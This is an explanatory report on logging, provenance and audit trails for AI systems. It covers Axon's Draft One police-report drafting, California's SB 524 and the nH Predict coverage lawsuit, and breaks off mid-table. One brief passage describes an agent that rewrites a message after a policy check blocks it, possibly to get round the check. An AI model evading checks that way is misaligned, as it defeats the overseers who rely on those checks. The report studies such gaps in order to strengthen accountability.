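# Logging, provenance and audit trails for AI systems that interpret, analyse and act

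## What logs, provenance and audit trails are, and three roles an AI system can play

Logging, provenance and audit trails are ways of recording what a computer system did, so that people can later work out how a result came about. Operators have kept such records for decades to find faults, trace break-ins and satisfy regulators. They now also need them for AI systems, such as a language model that drafts a report, a statistical model that scores a person, or an agent (a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through other software) that makes a payment. When the outcome harms someone, or someone disputes it, an investigator has to reconstruct the steps from whatever the systems recorded at the time, because missing records can't be added later. Anyone who drafts a logging law or builds a logging tool needs to know how much of the record can be the same for every AI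 system and how much has to depend on what the system does, but that question is unsettled.

### A frozen bank account

In an invented example, a bank customer writes through the bank's app that she is abroad and will send a large deposit to a new landlord this week. A language model summarises her message for the bank's other systems but leaves out the deposit. A second model uses the summary and the account's recent transactions to produce a fraud score, which is high because of a large payment to a new recipient. An agent receives the score and freezes the account. The deposit never arrives, the customer loses the flat, and she complains.

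An *event* is one thing that happened and that some system recorded, such as the arrival of the message, the call to the summarising model, the score or the freeze. Some definitions are wider. *Audit Trails*, a chapter in a 1995 security handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any action on a computer system as an event, whether or not it was recorded.

A *log* is a time-ordered set of recorded events. The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) describes a log as a series of entries, each about one event, and lists uses of logs in most organisations, including tuning performance, recording what users did and investigating attacks. The bank probably has at least three logs, one for each system, but they may not connect the freeze with the message that came in shortly before it.

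A *trace* makes that connection. It consists of the linked events of one run, each recorded with the event that triggered it. *Traces*, a documentation page from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project that sets common formats for such data, gives an example with three records. All three share a trace identifier, and each also has its own. Two of them have the first record's identifier as their "parent", while the first has no parent, which marks it as the start of the run. In the bank's trace, the score would have the summary as its parent and the freeze would have the score, so an investigator could follow the links from the frozen account back to the message. The links can cross process, network and security boundaries, so one trace can cover three systems running on three sets of machines.

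*Provenance* is the record of what went into an output, which process produced it and who was responsible for it. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), the introduction to the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, adds that this information can be used to judge whether a piece of data is of good quality, reliable or trustworthy. A complete trace can still lack provenance. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace records what each step did, but the investigator has to infer what each step relied on. The bank's trace could show that the summary triggered the scoring. The customer's complaint depends on whether the scoring model also used the summary as an input or used only the transactions, which is a matter of provenance.

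An *audit trail* is a set of records that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the operator can later reconstruct and check what happened. NIST's glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. One of its definitions of *audit trail* adds little to that, while another requires a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events leading to an operation. The stricter definition is the useful one, because a log's owner can record very little and still have a log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also recommends that the trail be tamper-evident, so that readers can detect later changes, and that it record the organisation's decisions alongside the technical events. For the bank, that would include the name of whoever allowed the agent to freeze accounts without asking a person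 first.

### Interpretive, analytic and execution steps

The bank's summarising model is an *interpretive system*, which turns source material into an account of it, as transcription and report-drafting tools also do. The fraud model is an *analytic system*, which turns data into a score, class, prediction or recommendation. The agent is an *execution system* because its output directly changes something in the world.

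The three roles also fail in different ways. A summary can leave things out or make them up, and people can detect this only by comparing it with the source text. A fraud score can mislead even when every input is accurate, so the person checking it needs the inputs, the model version and the cut-off above which the bank treats a score as alarming. With the freeze, the main issue may be whether the agent had permission to act on the score, even if the score was sound.

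This is a working division, and the roles can overlap. A summary that ends with the words "possible scam victim" has classified the customer, and a score that a fixed rule converts into a block is close to being an action. Roles apply to steps in a process rather than to whole products. One language model could write the summary, produce the score and then call the software that freezes the account. Nian and colleagues describe an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. Drafting the email is interpretation and sending it is execution. If the same agent also ranked the customers by urgency, it would play all three roles in one run, and a logging rule that assigned each product a single role would misclassify it.

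### Why an ordinary log fails the investigator

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a published convention for logging calls to a language model. It requires the type of operation, the provider and, where available, the model's name. It recommends logging various settings and the number of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions to the model, the input and the output are "opt-in", and logging software should not capture them by default. For tools, the outside functions that an agent can call, the name is recommended, and the arguments and result are opt-in.

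Under those defaults, the bank's investigator finds the model's name, the time it handled the request and the request's length in tokens. The log omits both the customer's message and the summary, so the investigator cannot see that the deposit in the message is missing from the summary. A later entry shows that the agent called the account-freezing tool, but without the call's arguments it does not identify the account, though the bank's core ledger should. The convention's list of fields for a model call also has no place for who used the answer afterwards, so the investigator cannot tell from that entry whether a clerk read the summary, only the fraud model received it, or nobody used it.

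NIST's 1995 handbook chapter observed that knowing a user tried to delete a log file is much more useful than knowing only that the user issued a delete command, perhaps on a personal file. Nian and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. In their example, a log records a database call but omits both the query and the returned data, so nobody can tell from the log what the action was.

OpenTelemetry's convention explains these choices. Prompts and answers are often large and sensitive, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and the people who keep a service running should not necessarily be able to read customers' messages. For systems in live use with heavy traffic or sensitive data, the convention recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. That would work well for the investigator, but the convention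 is still in development, and its section on a common way to write those references is only a to-do note.

### Logging for debugging and recording for audit

The defaults reflect a difference of purpose. NIST's handbook distinguished audit trails that support daily operations from those that an organisation keeps as a kind of insurance policy, unused until something goes wrong. Someone debugging wants to know how a system usually behaves, and a sample is enough for that. The classic example is Google's tracing system Dapper, an ancestor of today's tools. Its first production version kept on average one trace in 1,024, according to *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2014), a summary of Google's paper of the same name, and the team found that samples this small were enough for many common uses. In the original paper, Google's engineers counted sampling among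 the choices key to Dapper's success.

If the bank sampled at Dapper's rate and wrongly froze 1,000 accounts, it could expect to hold the trace of about one of those freezes, and there would be a better than one-in-three chance that it held none. Sampling that keeps the slow and failed requests and discards most of the rest would not necessarily help. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* page advises developers that they do not need every trace when most requests finish quickly and without errors. The agent's request to freeze an account fits that description, because the tool responded promptly and without an error. The harm came from what the request did, which speed and error codes do not show.

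An audit also needs records that a developer has little reason to keep. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need the model version, prompt templates and settings that were live in that channel that day, and the switches that controlled which customers saw the chatbot. They also need to know who approved the release, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix and on whose authority. Ojewale and colleagues argue that in many current deployments this material is scattered across experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads. Developer tools capture the technical part fairly well but usually omit the approvals. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines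 audit as the production of evidence for auditors, regulators and the people who respond to incidents, and says it "is not logging tagged for compliance".

### Five questions

NIST's handbook distinguished the audit trail from *auditing*, the review and analysis that draws on it. Nian and colleagues distinguish three concepts. *Accountability* is the goal that someone can determine whether the system complied with the rules and who was responsible if it did not. A system has *auditability* if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing events from the evidence and judging them.

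The paper's thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to a tautology under those definitions, and it is too strong in the everyday sense of "accountable". A court could order the bank to compensate its customer without learning which model dropped her sentence. But the bank would need the evidence to find the step to repair, or to divide the compensation bill with a supplier.

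More useful is the paper's account of what an audit has to establish. It writes the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where *s* is the action under review, *c* the context in which it occurred, *ν* the finding that it complied with a stated rule or violated it, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the record. In plain words, an investigator asks what happened, in what context, whether it was allowed, who was responsible, and whether the record can be trusted. Nian and colleagues also attach measures to each question.

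Establishing what happened depends on being able to recover details such as the missing account number. Context is easier to overlook. In the paper's email example, the agent first tried to send a different message, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the message, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or tried to get round it. If the record contains no approval step, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval, an ambiguity the paper leaves open.

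The record may show that an action was allowed, show that it was not, or lack the information to decide. Suppose the bank forbids freezing an account without a human's approval. If none of the relevant entries has an approval field, nobody can tell from the record whether any of the agent's freezes broke the rule, and logging ten times as many events would not help. Nian and colleagues prove this in a short proposition that they concede is not deep. Whoever designs the record therefore decides in advance which rules anyone can enforce later. The argument covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes rules like "The summary must be fair to the customer," so for interpretive steps a person will often have to compare the output with the source.

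Responsibility usually passes from a user to an agent to a tool to an outside service, perhaps with a human approval in between, but logs tend to record only the last link in this chain. Tallam finds that software that grants permissions likewise typically keeps only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation. At the bank, that caller is the agent, so the manager who set the cut-off score does not appear in the record.

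The fifth question affects the other four because even full, orderly answers to them are worth very little if the bank can quietly edit its log after the complaint arrives.

Even good answers to all five questions leave a gap, because audit trails establish the order of events but do not explain them, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The customer's record might show that the summary omitted the deposit and that a high score followed, but the score might have been high anyway. To find out, someone would have to run the scoring step again with the missing sentence restored. This is called *replay*, and it is possible only if the bank kept the inputs and the model.

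### Following data across organisations

So far the three programs have belonged to one bank, but in practice the summariser might come from a software vendor and the score from a fraud-detection firm, with only the agent under the bank's control. Singh, Cobbe and Norval addressed this situation in *Decision Provenance* (2019), before language-model agents existed. They argued that research on accountable algorithms concentrated on the model that makes a decision and neglected the systems around it. When data flows from one organisation's system into another's, whoever is tracking it usually loses sight of it. A faulty sensor can then cause failures several systems away that an investigator has no way to trace back to it.

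Their remedy extends a method scientists already used to make their computations reproducible. Decision provenance means recording the whole *decision pipeline*: the inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision, its later effects, and the organisations involved at each point. They compare it to tracking goods through a supply chain. An investigator would use the pipeline to find where to look before examining a particular model. For the frozen account, the investigator would first establish that the deposit disappeared at the vendor's summariser, and would examine the fraud firm's model only if something pointed to it.

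Singh and colleagues proposed a programme of research and acknowledged obstacles to it. They expected provenance to be recorded by a mixture of two methods, each with drawbacks. Developers can build recording into each application, but it then captures only what they thought to include. The operating system can also record every flow of data among the programs it runs, which misses less but produces enormous volumes of data and covers only that system. People would have to supply what software cannot observe, such as an employee's intentions. Firms also have conflicting incentives, because provenance records can clear them of blame but can also establish their liability. Each firm in the chain therefore has grounds to doubt the records it receives from the others.

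They also wanted a common representation, so that one organisation could read another's records, and pointed to the World Wide Web Consortium's standard as a base. But they doubted that a single vocabulary would be enough, because a traffic-management system needs to capture different information from an e-commerce site, and each field might need its own extensions to the shared core.

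## A system that interprets: police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police already use Draft One, a product of the American police-technology company Axon, to write the first version of an officer's report from body-camera audio. The officer edits and signs the report, and a prosecutor may then rely on it when deciding whether to charge someone. Until December 2025, Draft One did not keep the model's text for later comparison, so anyone who disputed a sentence had only the recording and the signed report.

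### From the recording to the charge

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a draft report. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence store and speech-recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes after the recording stops, the officer can ask for a draft. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length. The software then suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate answers and other notes. A language model turns the transcript and the officer's entries into a narrative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, says the model is a variant of ChatGPT and works from the recorded dialogue, not the video.

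Where the audio lacks information, the draft has a bracketed gap that the officer must fill or delete. Departments can switch on two further checks. One plants absurd sentences in the draft (Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels) and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires or recommends that the officer change between 10 and 40 percent of the words, though moving words around counts as a change. According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered the planted errors essential but found that they reduced the time saved, and it dropped the product after a free trial. Axon told one Colorado department that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

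Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that the report accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events" and that they are willing to testify to it. They then submit the report in Axon's records system or paste it into another company's. An officer can copy up to half the draft in small pieces before the software prompts them to sign.

The signed report is often the only official account of an incident, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024). California's public defenders told legislators that prosecutors rely "virtually 100 per cent" on police reports when they file cases. The defenders have an interest in the matter, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill discussed below, also cites the reports' role in charging decisions and in judges' decisions about release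 before trial.

If the case goes to trial, the officer may have to testify from memory, and the draft may have changed that memory. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, and that an officer could absorb a machine's in the same way. An Oklahoma City sergeant gave Fortune (2024) a harmless example: his AI draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but he did not remember hearing. The detail may well have been right, but an officer who signs Axon's standard statement on a report with such a detail is vouching for a recollection he doesn't have.

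### What Draft One kept and what it discarded

EFF's July 2025 investigation, based on public records and Axon's manuals and marketing material, found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. The draft was gone once the officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window. If the officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could check afterwards whether they differed. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, and almost nothing else about the tool's use.

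At a recorded roundtable, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said that not storing the draft was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". A colleague added that nobody makes an officer with a word processor save every draft. EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. EFF has the stronger argument. The product manager's worry has some basis, since a defence lawyer could read the model's mistake to a jury as if it were the officer's first account. But a clear label on the draft would address that and preserve the evidence.

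Departments also struggled to find the reports the tool had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required each one to include a disclosure sentence and could search for the words "draft one". Axon had its own internal record of which reports used the product, and exported the data for the Colorado department when a journalist asked for the reports.

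EFF went further and concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit the product's use, in part because it found no feature for listing every officer who had used it. The claim about the missing feature looks too strong. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (May 2025) already had a section on creating usage reports, and the 2026 edition describes a report that covers all users. Such a report shows how often the product was used, but not what the model wrote.

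In a written response to the criticism, Axon said that safeguards make the tool's use "visible at every stage". This addresses the concern about hidden use but doesn't explain why the draft is missing. A month before EFF's report, Axon's *FAQ* (2025) had described a scheme for participating agencies in which software compares each draft with the submitted report, removes personal details, and stores summaries of the officers' edits for up to seven years so that Axon can improve the product. Comparing the two texts was therefore feasible and useful to Axon. The summaries would be of little use to a court, because the filtering is meant to prevent anyone from connecting them to a person.

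In December 2025 Axon added an option to keep the original drafts, citing new legislation in its release notes (2025). Only state and local police in the United States can use it, and it is off until an administrator turns it on. It saves the model's text before the officer starts editing, but none of the edited versions.

### Whose words, and whose mistake

Suppose a witness says "he didn't have a knife", and the signed report has her saying that he did. An investigator would look for the stage at which the wrong words first appear:

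- If the transcript is already wrong, the speech recognition misheard her.
- If the transcript is right and the first draft is wrong, the fault arose when the model wrote the narrative.
- If the draft is right and the signed report is wrong, someone changed it afterwards, through bad memory or for a worse reason.

Without the draft, the last two cases look identical, so a dishonest officer can blame the software and an honest one can't show that the software was at fault. Before such tools existed, a mismatch between the report and the recording could be attributed to whoever wrote the report.

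The middle case includes faulty inferences as well as misreadings. The California committee's analysis recounts testimony about a medical note-taking system that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. A perfect transcript would not have prevented that inference. EFF gives a police equivalent, a report which states that "the subject made a threatening gesture". A model that receives only dialogue cannot detect a gesture. The officer may have described it aloud at the scene or added it later, or the model may have guessed.

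Keeping the first draft is of limited help because Draft One discards the notes the officer gives the model beforehand. The model works these notes into the narrative, but the audit trail shows only whether there were any. If a gesture appears in the retained draft but not in the transcript, the model may have invented it or the officer may have put it in the notes. Departments can also let officers generate a draft without a recording, from what they type or dictate, in which case the discarded notes were the only source.

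A widely repeated story from Utah shows how hard it is to check what happened without these records. In December 2025, FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that an AI-written report in Heber City had described an officer turning into a frog. A sergeant explained that the camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the account in January. But the Park Record reported that the city's police chief had told the council a very similar story in late October, before his own department's trial had started. He had heard it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, and in that version the television was showing something like *Harry Potter*.

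It is also unclear which product made the error. Vice's *An AI Generated Police Report Claimed a Cop Transformed Into a Frog* blames Draft One. FOX 13's account mentions both tools that Heber City was testing, Draft One and a rival called Code Four, and seems to imply that Code Four was responsible. There may have been two incidents, or one story that was retold about a different department.

Film dialogue leaking into the transcript is a plausible cause. In the West Jordan version, at least, the magical frog could also be an error that Draft One inserted on purpose, if the department was using that product with the deliberate-error setting on. (Heber City had it off.) The transcript and the model's original output would settle this in minutes, since Axon's retained drafts exclude the deliberate errors. Readers notice a frog, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft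 might have attributed a threat to the suspect and still read normally.

### SB 524, clause by clause

California's legislature responded to the problem with Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the Penal Code. The enacted text, as published by CalMatters (2025), has five parts.

**Disclosure and signature.** Every police agency must have a policy on reports wholly or partly written by AI. Such a report must name each AI program used and state prominently, on each page or in the body, that AI was used. The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts "are true and correct". Axon's standard statement differs slightly because it covers the officer's recollection, but departments can replace it with their own wording.

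The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. Under the same clause, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which largely addresses Axon's worry about disclosure.

For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage used to create the report.

A vendor may use the police data only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, but it may also access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system.

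The law covers systems that draft a narrative from body-worn or in-car camera recordings, or from an officer's dictated report. It defines a "first draft" as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". This definition doesn't clearly cover a draft that already contains the officer's typed notes.

The bill's first version required agencies to keep every draft, and wording in the July committee analysis would have required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed a report. The final text contains neither requirement. A reader can compare the first draft with the signed report and see what changed overall, but if a supervisor rewrote a paragraph in between, the law doesn't require any record of it. The section also sets no penalty and assigns no one to check compliance.

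### Objections, and the first year

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, argued that a label on every page would stigmatise reports and give defence lawyers a way to attack them, even where AI had done very little. It also objected to the cost, feared that record-keeping mistakes would look like misconduct, and warned that the law might cover spell-checkers. The last objection is weak because the law's definition covers only systems that draft narratives. The cost also looks modest. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) reports an estimate of possibly more than $150,000 across roughly 600 agencies, or about $250 each if the total is near that figure.

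The stigma objection is more serious, because a lawyer could use the label to cast doubt on a careful officer. But the retained draft can help that officer by showing the errors the officer caught. The Senate committee's September 2025 analysis lists two sheriffs' offices as opponents. It no longer names the officers' association or the California Police Chiefs Association, which both opposed the bill in July. Prosecutors Alliance Action, a prosecutors' group, was among the supporters.

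Some prosecutors object to the reports themselves. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance, though it did not rule out that the products could become reliable enough. An office with such a rule depends on disclosure of AI use, because a finished AI-assisted report can look like any other.

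Evidence about how SB 524 has worked in 2026 is thin, and most of it concerns policies and software settings. The San Diego Police Department explains in a 2025 order that it needs a policy whether or not it uses any AI programs. The public defenders who sponsored the bill had claimed that Draft One could already meet all of the bill's requirements with a change of settings. But EFF concluded in a July 2025 investigation that Draft One could not comply because it kept no drafts, and EFF was right at the time. Since December, the sponsors' description has been roughly accurate, if a department knows which settings to change.

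One of those settings makes Draft One delete each draft when the associated recordings reach the end of their retention period. This would break the law if the department keeps reports for longer than recordings, and Axon's guide warns such departments to leave the option off. It isn't yet clear whether defence lawyers routinely obtain the drafts, or what they find in them.

Departments have kept adopting these tools. Heber City's police chief told KPCW in May that a report that once took an hour now takes about ten minutes (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026). The California committee cites a randomised trial, the only one it knew of in mid-2025, that found no measurable time saving.

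### What a drafting system needs to record

The table compares what an investigator would want with what Draft One keeps when draft retention is on, according to Axon's 2026 guide, and with the minimum that SB 524 requires.

| Record | Draft One | SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Source recording | Identifier of each recording | Required |
| Passage behind each statement | Not listed | Not required |
| Officer's notes to the model | Only whether there were any | Not required |
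| Prompt, model version and settings | Incident details and changes to settings | Name of the program |
| First output | Kept | Required |
| Each edit and its author | Not kept | Not required |
| Who relied on the result | Signing officer only | Signing officer only |

The second row is the most specific to interpretation, and other products show that it is practical. Abridge makes software that drafts medical notes, and *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes how a clinician can highlight any text in a note, see the matching passage of the transcript and play the original audio. Axon's own Brief One, which summarises evidence, lets a user jump from a key moment to that point in the recording. Draft One shows the transcript beside the draft, but the officer has to find the matching passage. By default, a newly created user role in Axon's system can read transcripts and generate drafts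 but cannot play the recordings, so some users can't listen to the passage at all.

If each sentence had linked to its source in the recording, anyone who played the linked audio would have noticed the film dialogue. Such links can't reveal omissions, because an omission has no sentence to link from. To catch those, the software would have to list the passages of the transcript that no sentence in the draft reflects. In the frozen-account example, that list would have included the customer's line about the deposit.

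The prompt and settings matter because the same recording may not produce the same draft next year. Length and incident type already vary by request, and Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's style rules. An investigator who wants to replay a disputed draft needs the exact instructions, learned rules and model version that applied at the time, along with the officer's notes. Storing those notes means keeping more of what victims and witnesses said, so access to them needs limits.

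Edits are technically the easiest item to log, since ordinary word processors track them. The log should name who made each edit, because a supervisor or records clerk may also have changed the text.

The last row matters most when someone discovers a fault that affects many reports, such as a model version that tends to drop the word "not". The department could then list every report drafted with that version. To find the people affected, it would also need to know which supervisor approved each report, which prosecutor charged someone based on it, and which judge read it before deciding on bail. Draft One's audit trail ends at the officer's signature, and the later decisions are recorded in other offices' files.

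## A system that analyses: predicted length of stay and the end of insured care

nH Predict produces a short report estimating how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Unlike the disputes over Draft One, where the tool's first output was missing, the dispute over nH Predict is about how the insurer's staff used the output. Patients and their families allege in a lawsuit that UnitedHealth let the estimate determine when it stopped paying for care. UnitedHealth says that physicians make those decisions and that the tool only helps with planning. No court had ruled on which account is right by late September 2026.

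### From patient data to denial letter

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. In its Medicare Advantage branch, private insurers provide the benefits under contract with the government. One benefit is a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after hospital. Medicare pays only while the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and, in practice, can get it only as an inpatient in such a facility, so the insurer has to keep checking whether the patient still qualifies.

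UnitedHealth's plans gave this work to naviHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company the following May. The fullest description of the process is in a filing from one side of the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

The model compares a new patient with earlier ones. According to a summary of the complaint in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, it uses the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, along with a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth lists the outputs as the expected length of stay, likely gains in function, intensity of therapy, risk of returning to hospital, support needed at home, and where similar patients went afterwards.

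A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, receives this report and uses it to help choose the date of the next review. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician. Coordinators can't deny care themselves. If the medical director decides the patient no longer qualifies, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage and can appeal. NaviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

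The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies that the tool decided his case.

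### The reported target

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated naviHealth in 2023 using internal documents and interviews with staff. According to a news report on their findings archived by the AI Incident Database, managers told coordinators in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and narrowed this to 1 percent in 2023. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One former coordinator told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) adds that the physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed a longer stay.

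For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would have left coordinators no discretion. But STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls it an "overall target", which could mean an average. In that case, a coordinator could offset one patient's stay of ten days longer than predicted by sending another home ten days early. Both versions put pressure on staff but harm different patients, so an investigator would need the exact formula and a list of the people whose results it measured.

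The 16.6-day estimate comes from the records of a patient named Walter, which STAT obtained. According to a passage reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman*, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her payment denial followed two days later. This is better evidence of reliance than any overall statistic, because it shows a physician citing the prediction to support a conclusion about one patient. However, Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, and the physician might have reached the same conclusion without the estimate.

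### What the denial and appeal rates can show

In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's figures that UnitedHealth denied 8.7 percent of claims for such care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The judge handling the exchange of evidence also relied on the report when she stated that the rate had more than doubled, but she was deciding which documents were relevant, not why the rate rose.

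The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't isolate the tool's effect. In 2019 UnitedHealth's plans took on naviHealth's reviewers, training and procedures along with its software, and any of these could have raised denials. Care after hospital also includes stays in rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict.

The "90 percent error rate" often quoted in coverage of the case is weaker evidence. Potter traces it to the complaint, where it is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving the other 99,800 untested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also shows only that someone later disagreed with the outcome, perhaps after seeing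 newer medical records. It doesn't show whether the first reviewer had followed a prediction.

### How a prediction can matter without deciding

UnitedHealth has answered consistently. When the suit was filed in November 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions are based on the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group states that only physicians deny coverage, one patient at a time, without relying on nH Predict.

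Even if that is true, the tool could still have a large effect, because the company also says coordinators use it to help set review dates. Suppose two patients recover at the same pace and both are borderline on day 14. The tool predicted 15 days for one and 25 for the other, so the coordinator reviews the first on day 14 and the second on day 24. A physician who has never seen either prediction ends the first patient's coverage on day 14. The second patient gets at least ten more days of coverage only because the tool predicted a longer stay.

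A target would strengthen this effect. A coordinator moves away from the target by approving days beyond the prediction, but can instead refer the case to a physician, who may end the stay. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. To test that claim, an investigator would need to know why each review took place on the day it did, and a record that begins with the physician's decision would not include that information.

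### The records in Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on how much care anyone needed. The remaining legal question is therefore largely how far people relied on a score when making those decisions.

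UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrower question of whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the evidence-gathering that way, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). The plaintiffs had made 19 requests for documents, and the two sides could not agree on about half of them. She ruled on those, and on four written questions, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March. The main results were these:

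| Records the plaintiffs sought | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for reviewing stays | Granted for skilled nursing facilities, from 2017 |
| Documents on the tool's design, goals and use, and its developers' names | Granted |
| The tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines | Refused |
| Staff evaluation, pay and discipline | Granted for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care |
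| Reviews of the tool by the company's internal AI board | Granted |
| Projected savings from buying naviHealth | Granted |
| Names of staff involved in denial notices | Granted for 300 members of the proposed class |

The judge did not consider the source code relevant to a contract claim. That seems right for the question of who decided, because the code could show how the tool arrived at 16.6 days but not whether a physician deferred to that figure. The evaluation and discipline files are more useful here, because they can show what happened to staff who departed from the prediction. Checking whether 16.6 days was a reasonable estimate for a particular patient would still require the model and its data.

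The plaintiffs asked UnitedHealth how many claims it had processed using nH Predict. According to Riebel and colleagues, the company first replied that it had no such documents because it does not "process" claims with the tool. In December 2025 it agreed to respond. If the software logged each prediction and each time someone opened one, both sides could count those events without first agreeing on what the tool was for. None of the 19 requests specifically mentions such a log, though several are broad enough to include one.

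By February 2026 UnitedHealth had handed over nearly 55,000 pages. It then needed an extra month to comply with the March order because, its lawyers said, there was so much data and records going back nearly nine years were difficult to collect (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*).

A *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The defence responds to the plaintiffs' main theory of damages, set out in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance that promised human review. Under that theory, the general pattern of decisions matters more than any one patient's file. The court had not certified a class when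 UnitedHealth filed its answer three days after the order.

### Two reviewers with the same denial rate

An invented example shows what that pattern would have to contain. Reviewers A and B each decide coverage for 100 stays. For each reviewer, 20 patients have passed the discharge date the tool predicted and 80 have not. In this example, the prediction counts as advice to pay until that date and then stop.

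| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ended, patient past the predicted date | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Coverage ended, patient not yet at the predicted date | 2 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Denial rate | 20% | 20% |
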